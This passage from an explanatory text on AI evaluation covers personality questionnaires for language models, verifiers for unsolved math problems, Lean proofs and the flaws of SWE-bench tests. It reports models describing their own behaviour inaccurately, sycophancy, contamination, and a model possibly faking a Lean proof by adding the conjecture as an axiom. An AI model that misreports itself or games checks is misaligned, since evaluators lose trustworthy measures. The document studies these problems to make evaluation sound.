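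Human averages lie near the middle of the scale. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a reference sample in which they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. A program that always gave the same rating would score close to that range on any scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. A "human-like" profile is therefore weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality. An unusual profile wouldn't count against the model having a personality, because a researcher could always conclude that its personality is unusual.

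The scorer can easily detect the contradiction by averaging the ordinary and reversed items separately. Agreement bias is the mean score on the ordinary items minus the mean score on the reversed items, calculated after the reversed items' scores have been flipped. In the example it is 4 − 2 = 2. It is 5 − 1 = 4 for a program that strongly agrees with everything, and about 0 for a consistent respondent.

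Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, calculated this number for three models on a 50-item inventory and compared it with the answers of 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. The human average was close to zero, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 1.5. A bias of 1.5 would be very rare in a person (p < 0.005). GPT-4's bias was higher than 89% of the human sample's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. One possible cause is training on human feedback, if the people who rated the models' responses preferred ones that agreed with them.

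Cronbach's alpha may not reveal agreement bias. If every respondent in a sample has the same bias, each rating shifts by a constant, which leaves variances and correlations unchanged. The trait scores can still be wrong. On a scale with six ordinary items and two reversed ones, a respondent who rates every statement one point too high gains six points and loses two, so the mean over the eight items rises by half a point.

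### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder form of this problem whenever they take a test from one group of people to another. A test has measurement invariance if two people with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. With X for the answers, ξ for the trait and g for the group, the condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

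where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once the level of the trait is known, the group gives no further information about the answers. If equally extraverted people in Boston and San Francisco answer "I am talkative" differently, a difference between the two cities' average scores may reflect the wording of the item and not their residents' extraversion.

Researchers usually test this by fitting the same factor model to both groups and checking whether the loadings are equal. Stricter versions of the test also require equal baselines and noise. The comparison is meaningful only if the model fits each group reasonably well.

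In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 different characters described in a few sentences ("I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily."). In human answers, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. No model's answers formed these groups, however the questions were presented, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between ordinary and reversed items.

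The comparative fit index, a standard measure of fit, should be at least 0.95. A model with all five factors scored between 0.24 and 0.58 on the three language models' answers. It scored only 0.71 on human answers to a similar inventory, so the Big Five model is far from perfect for people too. The difference between people and language models was clearer when the researchers divided each trait into the three narrower parts that the BFI-2's designers intended. Fit then rose to 0.90 for human answers but was about 0.5 for GPT-4's.

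The results looked better when measured by alpha. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, its average alpha was 0.94, higher than the human 0.87, even though a single-factor model fitted its answers for each trait badly. Items can correlate for reasons unrelated to the intended trait. If some of the 100 characters are pleasant and others are not, a model may give the pleasant ones high marks for every desirable quality. All five scales would then have a high alpha while measuring roughly the same thing.

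*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* uses results like these to argue against giving human tests to language models. Psychologists try out an inventory's items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and keep those that distinguish its members from one another. Personality is a theory of how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They recommend that researchers first find out how language models differ in behaviour, then build tests around those differences.

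The argument is a convincing objection to comparing a model with human norms, but it doesn't rule out every use of the scores. A questionnaire might measure something other than human extraversion and still predict, say, how long a model's replies are. Experiments can test this, and some researchers have reported encouraging results.

### The case for trait scores

The most thorough defence is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The study covers 18 models. The team created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the rating scale. Each respondent answered 419 items from two Big Five inventories and 11 other psychological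 tests, with every item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. The base version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 on the IPIP-NEO, but its instruction-tuned versions had reliabilities averaging in the mid to high 0.90s.

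Serapio-García and colleagues then compared each trait's score on the long IPIP-NEO with its score on the BFI. If both inventories measure extraversion, respondents who score high on it in one should score high in the other. The correlation, averaged over the five traits, was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest instruction-tuned PaLM model, and about zero for the base versions of Llama 2. The larger instruction-tuned models' scores also correlated with the other tests roughly as people's scores do. For example, respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression.

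Prompts could also shift the scores. The team combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to write prompts requesting nine levels of a trait. For 11 of the 12 models in this experiment, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the measured score was at least 0.80. The requested personality also showed in social media posts that four of the models wrote in these roles.

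This is good evidence that large instruction-tuned models can play a described character consistently, which is useful for designing chatbots with a particular manner. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that models can emulate traits because of the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding. But the evidence for validity comes largely from comparing questionnaires with other questionnaires. A model that understands English can give matching answers to "talkative" and "the life of the party" because the phrases are related in meaning, whether or not its behaviour elsewhere has anything to do with either. The posts are a stronger test, but they show how an explicit instruction affects writing style, and a questionnaire score taken without such an instruction might predict nothing.

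### Trait scores and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on questionnaires with how the models behaved. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control in pursuing goals), then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

The researchers measured risk-taking with a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points from good cards and losing them from bad ones. To test for social bias, they had the model match names associated with different groups to pleasant or unpleasant words. In the honesty test, the model answered factual questions and stated its confidence, once at the start and again on review. The researchers scored how well its confidence matched its accuracy and how well the two confidence statements agreed. To test for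 sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they asked the model for its view on a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then showed it the same dilemma with an opposing opinion from a user. They counted the model as sycophantic if it changed its view.

Han and colleagues used human research to predict the direction of the link between each trait and each task. For example, more extraverted people take more risks. About 24% of the links in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

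When no links are real, tests at the common 5% threshold still find about one in 20 significant. A share of 24% is more than chance alone would usually produce, so some of the scores probably vary with behaviour. But a user who relied on human research to interpret a score would be wrong about as often as right. The largest models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, the direction was the same as in humans in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, although only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

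The team also told models to be agreeable, using three kinds of prompt from earlier research, including the adjective method of Serapio-García and colleagues. The models then described themselves as far more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to the user. To measure this, the team fitted a statistical model to predict from a set of scores whether the agreeable prompt had been present. An increase of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the prompt had been present by at least 36. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the prompt, and the effect was mostly not significant.

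*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), however, reports that personality prompts can change performance on tests of capability and safety. This is compatible with the findings on sycophancy, because a prompt may affect one behaviour and not another. The problem with the questionnaire is that its scores shift strongly whether or not the behaviour changes.

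### Questions about one specific behaviour

The comparison may have been unfair to the models. The Big Five describe broad tendencies across many situations, and in people a trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a particular behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried narrower questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory from social psychology holds that people's intentions best predict what they do, and that intentions depend on attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control. One item reads: "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

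The study covered 11 models and four of the same kinds of task. For each model, the researchers varied the sampling settings and prompts to create 54 conditions, then calculated the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across them. In the most favourable set-up, the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, so the model's answers were in its context during the task. The average correlation for sycophancy, honesty and risk-taking was 0.40, within the human range.

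Under the same conditions, the Big Five had almost no predictive value. The most predictive trait for each of these three tasks correlated with behaviour at 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

The narrower questions did less well when the task took place in a new conversation with no record of the model's answers. The table gives the average correlations.

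| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The separate conversations are the better guide to practical use, because a developer who gives a model a questionnaire before release wants to know how the model will later behave with users who never see the questionnaire.

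To find the cause of the collapse on sycophancy, Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself across the two set-ups. Its questionnaire answers were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but its behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questions had evidently changed what the model did next. The questions came in opposite versions, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and a model asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. When the whole test takes place in a single conversation, the questionnaire itself can therefore make the model's behaviour match its answers.

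The results for honesty and implicit bias largely held after the separation, but the link for implicit bias ran in the opposite direction. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The link is stable enough to be useful to someone who knows about it, but anyone who took the models' answers at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

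Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between their answers and their behaviour over all tasks in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had looked very good in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next but did not restore the link with behaviour for any of the other nine.

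### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the problem is that these questionnaires measure human traits. A model might have no stable level of neuroticism yet still differ reliably from other models in how often it refuses requests or adds disclaimers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this idea with 300 new items about such behaviours. The items described observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

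Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors, none of which matched a Big Five trait. The factors were excellent by the usual internal standards. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and nearly the same five appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the data separately.

To check whether the answers were accurate, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave a model a chance to show one of the behaviours without requiring it. Each model responded to each request five times, giving 2,500 responses in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on all five factors, and three language models acting as graders rated the full set. No grader rated models from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

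| Factor | What a high score means | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and model graders | People and model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
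| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The questionnaire's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain a figure this low. The ratings' reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, and the maximum expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, or roughly 0.55 to 0.78. The model graders, which were given the responses but not the questionnaire, came much closer to this maximum.

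Guardedness is the most telling case because people and model graders agreed on it most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above. Verbosity was the only factor on which questionnaire scores came close to human ratings, and even those scores barely correlated with the number of words in a response (0.12).

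With only 25 models, some of them closely related, the estimates for single factors are imprecise. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The study is strong evidence against a moderate correlation on average, but there could still be a real one on verbosity. The results also depended heavily on question format. Contreras had written 60 of the items as short scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings on these were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). At least one of the two formats must therefore be a poor measure of those tendencies.

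For responsiveness, questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with grades given by models, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. An evaluator who used model graders to avoid paying human raters would have seen only the higher figure. The questionnaire answers and the model grades may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that the models learned in similar training. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm did not account for the result. The gap between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04) and came from one of many tests, so it needs repeating. Still, agreement between two measures that both come from language models is not enough to show that either matches human judgement.

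### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

A test that wrongly shows a model to be free of racism could do more harm than a personality score that predicts nothing, because a company might rely on the result when deciding whether to release the model. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using 17 models and three established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values.

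The researchers paired each questionnaire with a task that real users might set. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotyped words of kinds known to affect hiring. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, from a fixed list of 20 per city. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the user's race, and the researchers measured how much more the models steered white users than Black users towards better-off areas. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

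The answers were moderately reliable. Rewording the items changed the models' answers about as much as it changed those of 150 people. Reversing the order of the options, so that the list started with "strongly agree", had a much larger effect on many models, though it should make no difference to a respondent who has an opinion. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on sexism.

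Scores on the three questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, also tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Serapio-García and colleagues offered the same kind of evidence for the Big Five, but here it did not predict how the models behaved. Correlations between the questionnaires and the tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that behaved worst in the tasks tended to have the lowest scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Within some model families, the larger versions scored lower on racism but showed more bias in their housing advice.

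Jung and colleagues suggest that openly prejudiced statements activate a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a questionnaire measures how well a model recognises a sensitive topic. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The study also matched each questionnaire with only one task, and word counts are a rough measure of sexism in a letter. Other tasks might give different results, but anyone who wants to use the questionnaire scores as evidence that a model is safe has the burden of proof.

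### Rating samples of behaviour

Contreras, like Jung and colleagues, recommends giving a model realistic tasks and judging what it does. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is overcautious can collect its responses to a range of borderline requests and have people rate them for caution, instead of relying on the model's description of itself.

The sample has to cover the situations in which people will use the model, because behaviour varies with the setting. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,200 scenarios about 20 behavioural patterns, including organisation, financial risk-taking and modesty. In some scenarios the model said what it would do, in others it advised a user about daily life or a task, and in the rest it carried out a task itself. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. For organisation, the choice was between starting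 with a loose arrangement and first setting up fixed categories. Neither option was morally better, so a model could not pick the one that made it look good.

The profiles were highly repeatable within one type of setting. When the researchers split the scenarios into two halves, the profiles from each half correlated at 0.93 on average. The profiles differed more between settings. Those from the two kinds of advice correlated at 0.89, but those from first-person choices and from tasks at only 0.63. On a typical pattern, the share of choices in one direction varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. A model that chooses cautiously when asked about itself may take more risks when carrying out a task, so a single score for "caution" would hide a difference that matters to users.

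The behavioural profiles also differed from questionnaire scores on the same patterns by an average of 22.7 points out of 100. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for rash behaviour under negative emotion, which the models often reported but seldom showed in the scenarios. These gaps are hard to interpret because a questionnaire score of 60 is not equivalent to a choice made 60% of the time, so some gap would remain even if both methods ranked the models identically. Each scenario also offers only two prepared options, which makes it easy to score but leaves out most of what a model could do. Liu and colleagues tested fairly small, old models with public weights, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

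Free responses avoid the prepared options but take raters more work. In Contreras's study, each model's human score rested on a median of 37 ratings, and people often disagreed about individual responses. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in test theory, predicts how reliability grows with the number of ratings. Raising the reliability for verbosity from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or about 330 per model. Guardedness, which people judged more consistently, would need about two and a half times as many to reach 0.80. The formula assumes that the extra ratings resemble the existing ones. In practice, the evaluator should also add new requests, since 20 are too few to represent everything that users ask.

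A program can replace human raters for some behaviours, but only after its scores have been checked against human judgement. Contreras tried several automatic counts on the same responses. Word count correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of verbosity, which makes it a usable but imperfect measure. Contreras discarded a count of typical refusal phrases because it correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness. People tended to rate models as less guarded when their responses contained more of these phrases.

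## Programs that check an answer nobody wrote down

Counting refusal phrases failed as a measure of caution because the count was only a stand-in for the quality people were rating. For some tasks, a program called a checker can test directly whether an output has the required property, without comparing it with a stored answer. Checkers are useful because recognising a solution can be far easier than finding one or listing them all.

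### Ten lines and ten triangles

Suppose the task is to connect every pair of five points with a line and colour each of the ten lines red or blue, so that no three of the points are joined by lines of a single colour. One solution places the points at the corners of a regular pentagon and colours the five sides red and the five diagonals blue.

A checker for this task receives a list of ten colours. It goes through the ten sets of three points and rejects the colouring if the three lines joining the points in any set have the same colour. The checker accepts exactly 12 of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible colourings, although its code contains none of those 12.

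An answer key could list every solution to this puzzle, but larger versions have far too many colourings to search. With 42 points there are 861 lines and about 10^259 ways to colour them. Mathematicians have found colourings in which no five points have all ten of their connecting lines in one colour, and a computer can confirm such a colouring in seconds by checking all 850,668 sets of five points.

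The checker is much less helpful when a task has no solution. With six points, every colouring contains a one-coloured triangle. Each point has five lines, at least three of which share a colour, say red. If any line joining the far ends of those three is red, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise, the three lines joining the far ends form a blue triangle. A checker that only receives colourings would reject every six-point attempt without showing that the puzzle is impossible.

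### Verifiers for unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* applies this idea to problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It began as a pilot with 14 problems in January 2026. Each problem has its own checker, which Epoch AI calls a verifier.

The answer to some problems is a single object, such as a polynomial of degree 23 with integer coefficients whose Galois group is M23. The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For a typical polynomial of degree 23, all 23! rearrangements (about 2.6 × 10^22) qualify, but M23 contains only 10,200,960. It is one of 26 exceptional groups that mathematicians call sporadic. According to a University of Pittsburgh talk abstract, *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*, mathematicians had shown by 1989 that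 the other 25 are Galois groups of polynomials with integer coefficients.

The prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* asks the model for one line of text, a polynomial whose coefficients have fewer than 100 digits. A program can eliminate most wrong answers quickly. It factors the polynomial modulo a prime number p, treating two coefficients as equal if they differ by a multiple of p, and notes the degrees of the factors. For all but a few primes, these degrees match the cycle lengths of some rearrangement in the Galois group. The rearrangements in M23 have only 12 of the 1,255 possible patterns of cycle lengths, so factors of degrees 22 and 1, for example, rule the polynomial out. A typical polynomial fails this test at more than nine primes in ten. If a polynomial keeps passing, algebra software can determine whether it is correct.

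Other problems require a method that works for every whole number n. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* concerns a set of points and a collection of groups of those points, with every point in at least one group. The aim is to include as many points as possible while ensuring that, for any selection of the groups, at most n points lie in exactly one selected group. For n = 2, the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3} allow three points. Selecting either group alone gives a count of two, and selecting both also gives two, because point 1 lies in both groups and isn't counted.

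The best known construction had k_n points, where k_1 = 1 and, with ⌊ ⌋ meaning "round down",

k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋

This gives 3 points for n = 2 and 43 for n = 15. The model had to beat k_n by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15. Its answer was a Python function that takes n, writes out the points and groups, and runs in at most ten minutes on a laptop for any n up to 100.

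No program can run such a function on every n, so the verifier runs the model's method on a set of challenge numbers. Epoch AI picks numbers for which no construction is known and which are too large for a computer search to find one. A method that succeeds on them very probably works in general, but success does not prove that it does. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defends accepting such evidence on the grounds that it allows many more problems into the benchmark. Epoch AI checks each verifier by running it on an easier variant of the problem with a known solution, such as a degree-22 polynomial for the related group M22.

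### The first solutions

The hypergraph problem was the first that an AI model solved. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it came from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not solve it then or in several later attempts. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. Epoch AI then gave several other models four attempts each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the standard version of GPT-5.4 succeeded twice each. Three other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed all four times. Epoch AI did not check whether the successful models could also write a proof of the general result.

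By autumn 2026, AI models and mathematicians had solved at least five of the benchmark's problems, including this one. Another was the M23 problem, for which a team of mathematicians who used AI tools published a suitable polynomial in August. Its largest coefficients have only 14 digits. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 appeared the same month. This is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their 668 places, which a computer can confirm by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that the discovery appeared as a social media post and that some colleagues disliked this "one-tweet mathematics". But a post can be enough for this kind of result, because readers can check the matrix themselves.

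A verifier can't determine whether humans or AI deserve credit for a solution. Epoch AI attributed the M23 solution to humans because the team could not clearly separate its own reasoning from the AI's. It provisionally attributed the Hadamard matrix to AI. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. Epoch AI also removes solved problems from the benchmark because later models could look up the answers. It therefore doesn't report a percentage score for each model.

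### Faulty verifiers and impossible tasks

A verifier may accept a solution that falls short of what the mathematician who proposed the problem had in mind, as Epoch AI warned at the launch. Epoch AI has since found that some properties are harder to check than they first appeared, and in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of them, the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough, asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

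Some of the problems, like the six-point puzzle, probably have no solution of the required kind, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of at least 10% of the problems and hopes it is true of less than 40%. A model's failure on a single problem is therefore weak evidence about its ability, although failure on a whole tier would be more informative.

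Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* describes a problem that turned out to be impossible. In these elections, voters approve any number of candidates and a rule picks a committee of fixed size. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates whom all its members would prefer. The task was to construct an election in which no committee is in the core, but three researchers working with GPT-6 Astra proved that no such election exists. The proof was an important result, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved even though the benchmark's verifier could not check the proof and could never have accepted an answer.

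The need for a verifier also biases the choice of problems. The answers are concrete objects or algorithms, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, which leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as developing a new theory. AI models may be unusually good at problems whose answers a program can check. If so, progress on this benchmark would overstate their progress in the rest of mathematics.

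### What Lean certifies

Proof assistants can check a much wider range of results, including proofs that something is impossible. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses Lean to grade attempts at 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied. For each conjecture, the model receives a formal statement and must submit a Lean proof of the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in the benchmark and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, since a model could otherwise add the conjecture as an axiom and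 "prove" it in one line. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the model, but still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in.

Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean and forgot "greater than 2", a model could disprove it immediately, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof, which would be correct but have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

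People therefore have to read the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. Of the 68 in the benchmark, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed them. People have to do the same checking whenever a company publishes results with Lean proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had released four days earlier. They found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

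Lean also doesn't measure importance, and certifies a trivial theorem in the same way as a famous one. Bloom chose the Erdős problems from 652 unsolved ones, and required that a solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Such judgements can change. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped the hypergraph problem, which GPT-5.4 Pro had solved in March, from its other benchmark because it decided that the problem had never been notable enough.

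Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than writing it for human readers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 18-page version could cite a deep earlier theorem, but the Lean version had to prove it because Lean's library did not yet include it.

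Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so a model could fail the benchmark by running out of money or time after it had found the right idea. At the launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems under these limits, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five. By the end of October, 17 of the problems had been solved, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

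This extra burden is one reason Epoch AI built separate verifiers for its Open Problems. When a proof is written only in ordinary prose, expert referees usually have to read it, as they do for the First Proof benchmark.

### Tests that reject good code

In AI evaluation, checkers are most often used on software, where the required property is harder to define than in mathematics. A good repair fixes the bug without breaking anything else. No program can test every way of using a large piece of software, so programmers run the software on selected inputs and compare the results with what they expect.

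OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of 500 bug reports in which a model's repair must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass after the repair, which shows that the repair has not damaged the functions these tests cover.

These tests reject some repairs that work. OpenAI's audit of 138 items found 49 whose tests enforced implementation details, 26 whose tests covered functions that the bug report did not mention, and seven with other faults. These 82 items make up 59.4% of those audited and at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even though three experts had reviewed each item before its release to remove such faults.

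A model can still pass a faulty test if the answer was in its training data. The bug reports and their original fixes are public, and many companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce an original fix or the exact text of a bug report for some items. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because higher scores increasingly reflected what was in a model's training data.

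### Tests that accept unsuitable code

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of the opposite error. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into an open-source project's official code. They came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, which account for 95 of its 500 items. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For patches that had passed the tests, the main analysis used the maintainers' judgement of whether they would merge them. It counted patches that had failed as rejected.

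Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a corrected score of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Even after allowing for noise, maintainers would reject over 40% of the patches that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

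The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones. This is hard to confirm, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. But the gap also appeared when METR asked how close each patch was to being ready to merge and counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, and the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

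Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug, or broke other code, even though they had passed both sets of tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants a working program may not care about bad writing or ignored conventions, but a maintainer who will have to read and change the code for years has good reason to. The choice of standard greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers, though both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

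METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid patch for only one of those bugs. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had looked at the items where faulty tests were most likely. Correcting for wrongly rejected patches barely changed METR's results.

The study is good evidence that passing the tests was not enough for maintainers, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. Acceptance rates seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR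 included only the best models of their time. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have changed. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode are designed to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's code.

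## Comparing outputs in pairs

Judging a single output is hard because the judge has to keep a standard in mind and apply it consistently. For example, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only has to say which of two outputs for the same prompt is better.

Suppose a strict teacher would give one condolence letter 5 out of 10 and another 6, while a lenient teacher would give them 8 and 9. If the lenient teacher marks only the first letter and the strict teacher only the second, the worse letter gets 8 and the better one 6. If either teacher compared the two letters, the better one would win, because the teacher's severity would affect both equally. Comparison doesn't remove differences in taste, so a teacher who likes long letters will still prefer the longer one in every pair.

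### From Thurstone to school essays

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a theory of such comparisons in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of a thing varies a little from one occasion to the next, around a fixed average. When two things are compared repeatedly, the same one wins nearly every time if their averages are far apart, and the verdicts become more mixed as the averages get closer. The proportion of verdicts each way therefore shows how far apart the two things are, even for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime.

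Schools now use the method to assess writing. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, from No More Marking, a British company that runs such assessments, contrasts it with the usual practice of reading one piece and choosing the rubric category that fits it best. In comparative judgement, many teachers each read pairs of pieces and pick the better one, and an algorithm combines their decisions into a score for every piece.

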